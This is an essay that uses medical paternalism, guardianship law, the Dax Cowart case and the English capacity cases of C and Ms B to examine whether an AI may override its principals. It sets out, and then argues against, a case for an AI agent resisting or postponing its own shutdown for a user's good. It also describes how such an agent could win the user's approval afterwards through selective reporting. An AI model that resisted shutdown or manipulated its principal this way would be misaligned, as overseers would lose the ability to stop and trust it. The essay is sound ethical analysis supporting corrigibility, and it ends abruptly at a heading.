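# Medical paternalism and guardianship as analogies for AI that overrides humans

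## Paternalism, guardianship and the question they raise about AI

Doctors sometimes treat patients who refuse, and guardians make choices for people a court has found unable to choose for themselves. Both practices override a person's wishes for that person's own good, and philosophers and lawyers have long argued over when this is permissible. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Suppose a person orders an AI system to shut down, and the system, which aims to benefit that person, predicts that obeying will hurt them. May it keep running, as a doctor may treat a confused patient who refuses?

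Suppose an AI agent is negotiating with a bank for a woman whose house is days from repossession, and she tells it to shut down. The agent correctly predicts that she will lose the house if the talks break off tonight. She may be feverish and hardly aware of what she is typing, or she may be clear-headed and prefer losing the house to having software run her affairs. Whether the agent should obey depends largely on which is true. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, lists two questions among the field's underexplored problems. It asks when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" what a user says they want in the name of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. Medicine and guardianship law have had to answer both questions about human beings, so they are a natural place to look for guidance.

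### Paternalism and the unsafe bridge

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* lists three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests or values.

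The condition about motive excludes many cases of an AI resisting a badly timed shutdown, because much of the harm the shutdown could cause would fall on people other than the operator. An AI that kept a hospital's ventilators running against its operator's order would be protecting the patients. The case for doing so, strong or weak, would rest on preventing harm to others rather than on paternalism.

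Consent further narrows what counts as paternalism. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, discusses Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore his later pleas for release. Sailors who keep him tied are following his instructions. A woman who tells her AI agent at noon to disregard any shutdown order she sends after her evening sedative is binding herself in the same way. Grill regards it as an open question how far, and for how long, people may bind their later selves.

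The standard example of justified interference comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that a bystander might pull him back without truly infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. If the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, Mill thought others should only warn the man, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill made an exception for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

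Soft paternalists think others may interfere with a person's choice only when it is not informed and voluntary, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists think others may sometimes interfere even when it is both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man who speaks only Japanese is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a bystander cannot make the danger clear to him. A soft paternalist holds him until he learns whether the man knows about the danger, and lets go if he does, even if the man means to die. A hard paternalist may keep holding him. Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, calls the soft view "weak paternalism" and thinks it especially important in medicine, where illness, drugs and fear can all impair a patient's judgement. The hard view is far more contentious, as the case of Dax Cowart shows. Doctors kept treating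 his burns after psychiatrists had found him able to refuse treatment.

On the soft view, the agent dealing with the bank could at most pause long enough to tell the woman what she stands to lose and check that she has understood, which takes one message. Mill permits seizing someone only when there is no time to warn them, and an AI that has just received a typed order can usually reply with a warning.

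Another distinction is between factual mistakes and unusual values. A man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float is wrong about a fact, while one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous has unusual values. Someone willing to restrain the first man need not be willing to restrain the second. Similarly, an AI agent may be well placed to notice that its principal has missed a paperwork deadline, but that does not make it a good judge of how much the house should matter to her.

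### Capacity, guardians and wards

In medicine and law, whether others must respect a person's choice depends on decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that most theorists require: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. Statutes and courts use similar tests. A patient may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, or lack it until a drug wears off. For any single decision, though, the verdict is yes or no, because someone has to have the final say. Assessors judge how the person decides, not what they choose, so a dialysis patient who prefers death to more dialysis can have full capacity.

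When a person lacks capacity, a court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for them. The person is called the guardian's ward, and some US states call the arrangement a conservatorship. In 2017 the US Uniform Law Commission approved a model guardianship act that replaced the older term "ward" with "adult subject to guardianship". The US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) presents this change as part of a more person-centred approach.

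Someone who decides on another person's behalf can follow one of two standards. Under the best-interests standard, the decision-maker must choose what is best for the person, taking account of their wishes and values. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker must choose what the person would have chosen if able. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusions, needs blood. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker must refuse the transfusion if she would have refused it. Under best interests, the decision-maker must weigh her survival against her faith and could decide either way. A US *Guardianship Glossary* says guardians should use best interests only when they do not know what the person would have wanted. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes best interests the rule but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's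 past and present wishes and the beliefs that would probably have influenced the person's own choice.

### Principals, corrigibility and override

An AI's principals are the people or organisations it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users of those products.

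Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the engineering task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The ban on inappropriate influence has a medical parallel, because lying to people and withholding information they have a right to are standard forms of paternalism. An AI that talked the woman out of her order with a false account of the bank's position would have interfered with her choice just as much as one that blocked the signal.

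Overriding a principal means acting to defeat their order, rather than openly declining a task. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Claude may act as a "conscientious objector" by refusing work it finds abhorrent and arguing against instructions, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape to prevent a legitimate principal from stopping it.

An AI can usually refuse an order without overriding the person who gave it. If it declines to write a misleading advertisement, for example, its principal can still write one. An order to stop is different, because an AI that keeps working has already defeated the order. About all it can do without overriding its principal is object while it complies. Ignoring an order to stop therefore most resembles operating on a patient who has refused surgery, rather than declining to perform an operation the patient wants, because only the first overrides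 the patient.

### The argument from analogy

People who think an AI might rightly override its principal can begin from a case that nobody disputes. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a child in the path of a fast car. Pulling the child clear is right whether or not the child agrees, understands or gets hurt in the process. The post then observes that AI judgement surpasses human judgement in more and more domains, and asks at what point AI stands to humans as an adult stands to a child. In premises, the argument runs:

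1. It is sometimes right to override a person's choice for that person's own good, when the person cannot make the decision and the one who overrides knows better.
2. Principals sometimes stand in that relation to an AI.
3. So an AI may sometimes override its principal, even when the order is to shut down.

Few people would reject the first premise, and Mill himself made an exception for people who are delirious. The second premise confuses knowing less with being unable to decide. An AI may well know more than its principal about the matter at hand. Patients, too, nearly always know less medicine than their doctors, and the remedy is for the doctor to explain. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide, and someone who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts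 as able to understand. The premise also fits individuals better than organisations. Anthropic's list of principals includes companies, and medicine has no test of capacity for a company.

The comparison with a child makes these gaps easy to miss, because a small child lacks both the knowledge and the ability to use it. The comparison also shifts the burden of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that the burden is on those who object to paternalism when the person is a child, but on the paternalist when the person is an adult of sound mind. Describing adult humans as an AI's children therefore assumes, without argument, that they are like children in the ways that would justify overriding them.

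A narrower version of the second premise still holds despite these objections. People do become feverish, drunk or demented, and an AI agent that manages money for someone with dementia will sometimes receive orders that its principal cannot weigh. But the argument is still not valid even in such a case, because its first premise is only that overriding is right in *some* cases of incapacity and superior knowledge, and those might not include any of the AI's cases. A defender has to show either that incapacity and better knowledge are enough on their own to justify overriding, or that an AI can meet whatever other conditions the human cases require.

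### The same analogy turned against the AI

According to Kopelman, anyone who limits an adult's liberty bears a heavy burden of proof. They must show that the person is incapacitated or a threat to themselves or others, that the harm is likely and serious enough to justify interfering, and that the means are effective and the least restrictive available. Kopelman adds that doctors are private citizens and cannot restrain competent patients simply because they dislike the patients' decisions.

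The opening principles of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* are stricter about finding someone incapable. A person must be assumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat the person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, or merely because the decision is unwise. In the case of the woman and the bank, English law would therefore not accept the agent's judgment that she is incapable if its only ground is that her order will lose her the house.

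The strongest legal support for AI override comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which lets a carer restrain someone without a prior court order. The carer must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and must reasonably believe that they do, that the act is in their best interests, and that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to them. The restraint must also be proportionate to that harm. The carer therefore both makes the judgement and acts on it, as an AI that overrides humans would. However, the carer generally may not act against a decision by an attorney whom the person chose or a deputy whom the court appointed, and remains liable for negligence, which an AI system cannot answer for in court.

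Guardians hold wider powers than carers and face more supervision. According to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, the 2017 model act encourages courts to make the least restrictive orders that will protect the person and to adjust them as the person's abilities change. It also requires regular monitoring of guardians. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of losing human autonomy to AI, compares handing decisions to an artificial general intelligence with a conservatorship in which the guardian makes every decision about someone's life. The comparison raises the question of who or what would limit and supervise the AI, as a court does a guardian.

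This leaves room for some protective interventions by an AI. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that AI systems can provide justified paternalism in some cases. Its examples are software that disconnects scam calls or blocks the purchase of gift cards after a scam message, and a car that brakes when its driver is distracted. Like Odysseus, a person who knows their own weakness installs the scam filter "in a cool hour". The car's braking lasts only a moment, and neither example requires the system to resist its owner's decision to switch it off.

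Where existing AI law deals with stopping, it aims to ensure that people can stop machines. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a technical device, so the law must settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. An AI that refused to stop would need answers to similar questions about its refusal.

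### Five questions for every override

The human cases and the AI cases differ in so many details that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions supply them.

1. Who found the person unable to decide? It may have been a judge, a psychiatrist or a carer at the bedside. Trouble starts when the finding comes from the same party that wants to override, because disagreement can then pass for incapacity. Doctors in the fairly recent past often assumed that a patient who rejected beneficial treatment was incapable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records.

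2. Who gave the overrider its power? A guardian has a court order, and an attorney has the person's own earlier choice. A finding of incapacity does not by itself hand the decision to whoever made the finding. In medicine it usually passes to a relative.

3. On what evidence? An overrider needs evidence about the person's state of mind, about the harm that will follow, and about what the person values. An AI agent might have excellent evidence of the harm and next to none about the state of mind of someone it knows only through typed messages.

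4. Who reviews the override? External review means scrutiny by someone independent of whoever carries out the override, with power to stop or reverse it. Shutdown is peculiar here. The principal who gives the order may be the only person in a position to check the AI, in which case defeating the order also defeats the review.

5. Can it be undone? The answer can favour either side. A patient who dies after refusing treatment cannot reconsider, and this is much of the case for treating first and asking later. An AI that shuts down can usually start again, although the woman's house may have gone in the meantime. If instead it has put itself beyond her power to stop, and has misjudged her, she has no ready way to correct it.

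## Dax Cowart: treating a competent patient against his refusal

On 25 July 1973 Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, and his father tried to start their car in a dry riverbed in East Texas. They did not know that a pipeline beneath the riverbed was leaking propane. A spark set off an explosion that killed his father and burned about two thirds of Cowart's body. He ran almost half a mile for help and asked the farmer he met to bring him a gun. According to his New York Times obituary, *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), he lost both eyes and all his fingers except part of one thumb.

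Doctors treated Cowart for fourteen months, though he repeatedly asked them to stop. To disinfect his burns, they lowered him into a tank of bleach solution, which felt to him like alcohol on raw flesh even after heavy doses of morphine. His mother consented on his behalf. Parsi and Winslade recount in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* that one doctor, at a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, accepted his refusal. His mother and a lawyer then took him, against his will, to a burn unit in Galveston.

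The burn doctors told a psychiatrist, Robert White, that Cowart was irrational and depressed. They wanted White to find him incompetent so that his mother could become his legal guardian and authorise surgery on his hands. White found him "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", and a second psychiatrist agreed. The surgeons would not operate without consent from Cowart or a court-appointed surrogate, but the burn doctors continued the treatments he was refusing. Ten months after the accident, White interviewed him for the film *Please Let Me Die* (1974), which made the case famous.

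Cowart also tried to find a lawyer, as he described in a public dialogue with the legal scholar Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death*. Staff told him that the ward had no pay phone, that burn patients could not leave the ward, and that the telephone at the nurses' station was for staff only. A letter he dictated to a nurse ended up in his doctor's file. White eventually contacted a lawyer, who visited once and never reported back. The people Cowart wanted a court to stop therefore controlled his access to a telephone. The psychiatrists who assessed him had found that he had capacity, and no judge had authorised anyone to overrule him.

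It took seven years for his life to become worth living again, and in that time he twice tried to kill himself. He then qualified as a lawyer, campaigned for patients' rights and died in 2019, aged 71. In the dialogue he called himself happier than most people and admitted he had been wrong about what his life would be like. He also said he was not grateful to anyone for fighting his request to die, and that he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment in the same circumstances, knowing how things would turn out.

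### Whether the refusal was voluntary enough

The doctors had a good defence at first. Cowart arrived at the hospital disoriented and hallucinating, so soft paternalism allowed them to treat him until they knew whether he was able to decide. Other survivors' accounts support this. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) describes a study of patients with burns averaging 61 per cent of the body. All of them thought informed consent had been unrealistic at the time of injury, and none thought withdrawing treatment would have been right for them. Another survivor said it took him three weeks to a month to grasp his condition.

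But the patients in the study also said their capacity returned as they recovered, and after ten months Cowart was still clearly and consistently refusing treatment. Kopelman thinks the soft defence weakened as the months passed, and that the doctors "crossed a legal and moral line" by treating him without even a court hearing.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft view in most detail, in *Harm to Self* (1986). As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg protects a choice from interference if it is "voluntary enough". Coercion, factual mistakes, faulty reasoning, lack of careful thought and an emotional state unsuited to thinking all make a choice less voluntary. The more serious and irreversible the harm would be, the more voluntary the choice must be, so a refusal that will lead to death must meet a very high standard.

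Burt questioned whether Cowart's refusal met this standard, because Cowart had been young, athletic and proud of his body, and may have shared a common able-bodied picture of disabled life. His mother remembered him predicting that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. Feinberg could treat that picture as a factual mistake. Cowart replied that his future quality of life had been a distant second to his main reason, the pain, about which he was not mistaken.

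The pain raises a different doubt, because it arguably forced Cowart's choice. He later learned that his doctors could have done much more to control the pain, so he had been choosing between death and agony that they could have reduced. That gives a soft paternalist a reason to relieve the pain and ask again, but no reason to continue the same treatment in the same pain. The Galveston staff did try this when Cowart refused hand surgery. A medical student visited him daily and talked with him about why he was refusing. The director of the burn ward then promised as much pain medication as was safe, and Cowart agreed to the operation. According to Kopelman, he also saw it as the fastest way out of the hospital.

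A doctor determined to treat Cowart could still say that the refusal was not really his own. Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of his care, did not believe that "I want to die" expressed what Cowart wanted, and compared him to a child who objects to an injection but holds out his arm for it. The treatment was soft paternalism if Baxter was right, but hard paternalism if White was. Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, argues that most opponents of paternalism depend on this distinction and that it is surprisingly difficult to draw satisfactorily.

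Feinberg's variable standard makes this harder, because anyone who sets it high enough can reject every refusal that leads to death and still claim to be a soft paternalist. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, accuses Feinberg of stretching the soft category to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. One safeguard is to ask the doctor what a voluntary refusal from this patient would look like. If the doctor cannot describe one, assessing the patient again is pointless, because no answer the patient gives could count as a voluntary refusal.

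### Arneson's defence of hard paternalism

Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right, and he does not redescribe it as soft paternalism to defend it. He notes that interference comes in degrees. A seat belt law barely restricts how people live, while a religious government that dictates almost every choice leaves them little control over their lives. When the interference is slight and the benefit to the person is enormous, Arneson calls an absolute ban on interfering "fanaticism". Feinberg later moved some way towards this view. According to Pope, he conceded in 1988 that paternalistic reasons always carry some weight, though very little.

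Arneson also describes a young man, Tom, who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped to take home from a shelter. Tom is sane, well informed and aware that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles imply that nobody may use force to stop him. Arneson finds this unacceptable, because he thinks people have a duty not to throw away a life that could be worthwhile. He also argues that a ban on paternalism is unfair, because it favours people who already choose well over those who choose badly through no fault of their own.

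These are good arguments against an absolute ban, but they do much less to justify what Cowart's doctors did. Fourteen months of forced, agonising treatment is a far greater imposition than a seat-belt law, and Cowart's reason for refusing, unlike Tom's, was not frivolous. Arneson accepts suicide for pain relief when a patient is dying, the pain is beyond treatment and life has little left to offer. Cowart's pain was going to end and he had 45 years left to live, so Arneson's theory does not clearly protect his refusal either. Whether those years left him better off overall is partly an ethical question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, being respected as an independent agent may itself be part of a person's good.

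Pope also defends hard paternalism, but only under seven conditions. One is that the person's interest in making the choice is either weak or strong but irrational. Another is that no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative is available. Cowart's interest in escaping the pain was strong and hardly irrational. His doctors could also have tried better pain relief, longer conversations and, as Kopelman suggests, introductions to disabled people who were living well. They waited almost a year to call in a psychiatrist, and then did so to have him declared incompetent. The treatment was therefore unjustified even by Pope's standards.

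Kopelman's own conditions rule out overriding Cowart's refusal without reaching her further tests about the harm and the means. By the time of the film, he had capacity, endangered nobody, and was not behaving so bizarrely that others needed time to find out whether his choice was autonomous. Kopelman also warns that well-meaning people misjudge what is good for others. The doctors wrongly predicted that Cowart would recover some sight and be able to dress himself, and he was wrong about whether he could be happy without those abilities.

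### The argument from later gratitude

One defense of Cowart's doctors appeals to the fact that he was eventually happy to be alive. The argument is that they may treat him because he will later be glad of it, and nobody can complain of something they are glad of. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' paternalism in similar terms, as a "wager" that the child will come to see the wisdom of it.

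A person can be glad of an outcome without consenting to the act that caused it. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) discusses a traveller who is knocked out by thugs and misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller can be glad to have missed the flight and still demand compensation for the assault. Chwang believes that consent given afterwards can justify an act, but therefore distinguishes it from gratitude. On this view, people who consent afterwards do not mind what was done to them, and so give up any claim to compensation. Cowart was glad of the outcome but never stopped minding the treatment, so he did not consent even in this sense.

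In 2014 a car fire burned 58 per cent of Andrea Rubin's body, and doctors sedated her for about two months while her friends pleaded with them to let her die. According to Gerrek, Rubin says that she would have refused treatment if she had been able to, but that her father and the burn team were right to treat her anyway. Her injuries resembled Cowart's, although her pain was far better managed and she never refused treatment once she was awake. A doctor who expected both patients to be grateful later would have been wrong about Cowart.

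For Feinberg, whether an override is hard or soft depends on how voluntary the person's choice is when they make it, so even Rubin's approval would not turn a hard override into a soft one. Arneson illustrates this with young people who take up smoking knowing full well that older smokers tend to regret it. Regretting the choice later does not make it any less voluntary.

The evidence for predicting gratitude is also skewed, because it comes from survivors. It leaves out patients who died after doctors respected their refusal, who might have changed their minds, and patients who died despite forced treatment, who might have complained that they suffered for nothing. The study Gerrek cites used interviews conducted two to nine years after injury and, according to Parsi and Winslade, had six participants. Chwang considers the related objection that a patient may die before giving the consent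 a doctor was counting on. He replies that ordinary consent can also go wrong through bad luck, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If a reasonable belief excuses the surgeon, a reasonable expectation should excuse the doctor. That seems fair, but an expectation needs evidence to be reasonable, and interviews with six survivors provide very little.

Treatment may also change what the patient values. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells the story of an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. His gratitude does not justify the injury, since the injury helped to make him someone who would be grateful. Howard criticises "You'll be glad I did it" reasoning, a relative of the "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning that Harman criticised in 2009. In one example, a mother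 must decide whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve. The child may grow up glad of whichever decision she makes, so she cannot use his future gladness to choose between them. Howard concludes that future attitudes can help to justify a decision only if the decision-maker considers all the relevant possible futures.

When a patient refuses life-saving treatment, comparing how he would later feel about each choice is lopsided, because he will be alive to feel glad or sorry only if he is treated. Judging the decision by his expected gratitude will therefore nearly always favour treatment, however terrible the treatment is.

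Still, a change of values does not always make later approval worthless. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses Holt, who becomes a parent under unjust social pressure and comes to want things they did not want before. Raising a child makes Holt pay attention to the activity and see it differently, and preferences formed this way may still ground consent. Cowart's change of mind about disability looks similar, because he learned what the life was like by living it. Nobody was guiding him towards a conclusion that suited his doctors, and he concluded that they should not have treated him.

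### An AI that expects to be thanked

Suppose the AI agent negotiating with the bank ignores the woman's order to shut down because it predicts that she will thank it once her house is safe. The prediction may well be correct, but she could, like Cowart, be glad of the result and still object to being overruled.

The agent can also influence whether she thanks it. After the override, it may be her main source of information about what the bank offered and how close she came to losing the house. By choosing what to mention and when, it could win her approval without telling her anything false. Cowart's doctors had great power over him for fourteen months, but then he left, studied law and criticised their conduct in public for decades. An agent that handles a person's correspondence could keep shaping their opinion of the override for as long as they use it.

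This makes her approval weak evidence that the override was justified. Suppose she would thank the agent 95 per cent of the time after a justified override and, because it is persuasive, 90 per cent of the time after an unjustified one. Her thanks are then only about 1.06 times as likely if the override was justified, and should hardly change anyone's mind. The more persuasive the agent, the closer that ratio gets to one. An agent that could talk her into approving of anything could correctly predict her thanks for anything it did. One of the four objections to subsequent consent that Chwang considers most serious is that it would license mind control. An agent that treated expected thanks as permission would also have a reason to secure those thanks by persuasion.

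The best defense of the agent is based on irreversible harm rather than gratitude. A patient whom doctors keep alive can refuse treatment again the next day. Gerrek fears that listening only to Cowart could lead to the needless loss of "good and happy lives". By the same reasoning, the agent should delay obeying a shutdown order that would cause irreversible harm until it is sure that its principal means it.

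This is a serious argument for delay, and Burt makes a version of it for medicine. He thinks a doctor should tell the patient that the choice is ultimately theirs, then ask for time to relieve the pain and to argue. Cowart accepted much of this but wanted a limit. He would have allowed a day at most for a patient in pain like his, and perhaps weeks or months for one without such pain, but not years. Delay does irreversible harm of its own, because nobody can give a patient back the hours spent in agony. Cowart also expected that doctors would always use the longest delay allowed, and he did not know how a patient who had agreed to wait could make them stop. The woman would face the same problem with an agent that postponed its own shutdown for her sake, because the agent would decide how long she had to wait.

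## C and Ms B: how courts decide whether a patient can refuse

In a case like Cowart's, English courts first ask whether the patient has the capacity to make the decision. If so, the refusal is binding, and the court does not consider the patient's best interests. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the Court of Protection judge wrote that such a decision "does not have to be justified to anyone". A hospital that wants to treat a patient who refuses therefore has to show that the patient lacks capacity. In the two cases below, hospitals nearly did so on poor grounds.

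### C and the gangrenous leg

C, as the court called him, was 68 and had chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, and had come there from prison, where he was serving seven years for stabbing a former partner. In September 1993 his foot became gangrenous. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, the surgeon thought C would soon die without an amputation below the knee, and had at most a 15 per cent chance of surviving with more conservative treatment. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

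The surgeon still booked the amputation for five days later, hoping that C would change his mind. The Broadmoor authorities briefly thought they could go ahead if two surgeons agreed that C could not decide for himself. Two days before the operation, a solicitor saw C and established that he would not consent, and the surgeon made clear that he would not operate without consent. C did agree to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which worked, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

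C's own psychiatrist was sure C could not make the decision. An outside expert thought schizophrenia had reduced C's capacity but left him able to decide. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed the people treating him for the state of his foot. He could take in and remember what they told him. He did not really believe that he might die, and the expert could not tell whether this came from his illness, ordinary conviction or both. The surgeon had known many patients refuse amputation and saw nothing unusual in C's state of mind. He put the risk of death from the amputation itself at 15 per cent.

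Mr Justice Thorpe preferred the outside expert's evidence, partly because nobody had told C's own psychiatrist how far the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He concluded that her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of whether C could decide. Because that belief was out of date, she underestimated his ability to decide.

The Independent's law report *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) sets out the judge's test. A patient must take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to arrive at a choice. The judge found that C met this test because he understood the treatment, believed the information "in his own way" and had made a clear choice. The injunction also covered the future, in case the surgeon moved away or C went to another hospital.

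### Ms B and the ventilator

Ms B was 43 and had risen from social worker to head of department. In February 2001 malformed blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (High Court of Justice, 2002) put her chance of ever breathing unaided at less than 1 per cent. In March 2001 she first asked for the ventilator to be switched off, and her solicitors formally repeated the request in April.

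Two psychiatrists at the hospital then found that she had capacity, and staff agreed that she should have three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. The next day one psychiatrist changed her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity. The other did the same, and the staff called off the preparations. In August an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The hospital accepted this but still did not stop the ventilator. The doctors who had looked after her for months could not bring themselves to do it, and one felt she was being asked to kill her patient.

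They offered "one-way weaning" instead. The ventilator would supply fewer and fewer breaths over about three weeks, and staff would not restore full support if she failed to breathe alone. She would almost certainly have died this way too, but slowly and without painkillers. She refused, and sued in January 2002.

Mr G, a spinal surgeon, testified against Ms B. He accepted that she had mental capacity but thought she could not give informed consent until she had experienced rehabilitation, which might take two years. He had known patients who asked to die soon after their injuries and were later grateful that nobody had let them. But his study included nobody who still needed a ventilator after being discharged. His argument also implied that no patient in her position could refuse rehabilitation until they had been through it. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected it because people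 often have to make grave decisions without having experienced the consequences.

The hospital also argued that Ms B was ambivalent, because she had agreed to try rehabilitation and in April had seemed relieved that the ventilator was still on. Ms B explained that she had been relieved to put off the farewells, and had considered rehabilitation only while the psychiatrists' finding of incapacity denied her the choice she wanted. That finding had therefore produced some of the behaviour that the hospital later used to question her capacity. The judge thought it would be unjust to place much weight on her emotions during that period.

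Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist whose evidence the judge accepted without reservation, said that the clinicians had started from Ms B's decision rather than from her ability to make one, and that they had disagreed with the decision and kept looking for an explanation. The judge ruled that Ms B had had capacity since August 2001 and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully ever since. The judge awarded her a small sum in damages. Another hospital had already offered to take Ms B and carry out her wishes. The judge reminded her that she was still free to change her mind.

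Keeping Ms B on a ventilator against her will was an override, because ventilation is treatment. Her doctors saw themselves as declining to do something terrible. The judge did not require them to switch the ventilator off themselves, but she said that doctors who cannot carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will. For an AI agent that objected to shutting itself down, the equivalent duty would be to let someone else stop it.

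### What the tests ask

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* put into statute a test much like the one in C's case. American doctors more often use the four abilities introduced earlier, which Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a 2025 review of 23 assessment instruments, found that most are based on these four abilities. The three tests compare as follows.

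| C's case | Mental Capacity Act 2005 | Grisso and Appelbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Take in and retain the information | Understand it; retain it | Understand it |
| Believe it | No separate requirement | Appreciate one's situation and its consequences |
| Weigh it to reach a choice | Use or weigh it | Reason about the options |
| No separate requirement | Communicate the decision | Communicate a choice |

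The main difference is that the Act has no separate requirement of belief, although someone who cannot accept a fact may be unable to use or weigh it. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, suggests asking patients what they believe is wrong with them and what they think will happen without treatment. Patients who fail the appreciation criterion usually do so because of delusions or extreme denial. C's doubt that he would die might have counted against him on this criterion if his schizophrenia had caused it.

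This is the ability an AI could most easily conclude its principal lacks. A principal who doubts the AI's forecast resembles a patient in denial, but may have good reasons not to trust the AI. The doubt suggests incapacity only if something has gone wrong with the principal's thinking, which the AI cannot establish from its forecast.

Both tests also require assessors to help the patient. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who retains the information only briefly may still be able to decide. Appelbaum recommends treating any fever or sedation that impairs the patient's thinking and bringing in someone the patient trusts. When time allows, he would call a patient incompetent only after at least two assessments, at different times, had reached that conclusion.

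### The sliding scale

None of this settles how well a patient must understand or reason. In 1992 the English judge Lord Donaldson wrote, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required," a principle known as the sliding scale. The philosopher James Drane had proposed a version with three levels in the 1980s. Under it, a patient needed little more than awareness and assent to accept a safe and effective treatment, but a much deeper appreciation to refuse it at the risk of death. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended the scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989) as a way of balancing patients' self-determination against their welfare. They accepted its odd consequence, that someone may have enough capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

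C's case shows how much the scale can matter. When he first refused amputation, the surgeon estimated an 85 per cent chance that he would die. By the time of the hearing the danger was much smaller, but C had the same illness and the same objection. On a steep enough scale, he could have lacked capacity in September and gained it by October solely because the danger had fallen.

Appelbaum defends the scale as sensible policy and an accurate description of what courts do, although he thinks only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should count as incompetent. His example is a woman of 75 who seems depressed and has become increasingly confused. She refuses to have a gangrenous foot amputated, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Appelbaum would respect her refusal if she showed the four abilities, but he would expect a relatively high standard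 because her life is at stake.

The main objection to the scale is that it allows an assessor to treat disagreement as incapacity. Someone has to judge how bad each outcome would be, and an assessor who thinks death is the worst outcome will require the most capacity from a patient who disagrees. Ms B thought life on a ventilator was worse than death. If the court had measured seriousness by her values, she would have needed more capacity to accept the ventilator than to refuse it.

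A more modest version of the scale requires more evidence, but not more ability, when more is at stake. Dr Sensky wanted the highest degree of scrutiny in Ms B's case, and scrutiny does not favour either answer. This version is easier to defend, but it still goes wrong if the assessor simply compares expected harms. Suppose that letting an incapable patient die is *H* times as bad as overriding a capable one. Overriding has the better expected result if the probability of incapacity is above 1/(1 + *H*). If *H* is 3, the threshold is 25 per cent. About 26 per cent of medical inpatients lack capacity, so a doctor who reasoned this way could override an inpatient's refusal without asking the patient any questions.

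The presumption of capacity rules this out because it requires evidence about the particular patient. An AI that chose whatever had the best expected outcome would have no such presumption unless its designers added one.

### How well assessment works

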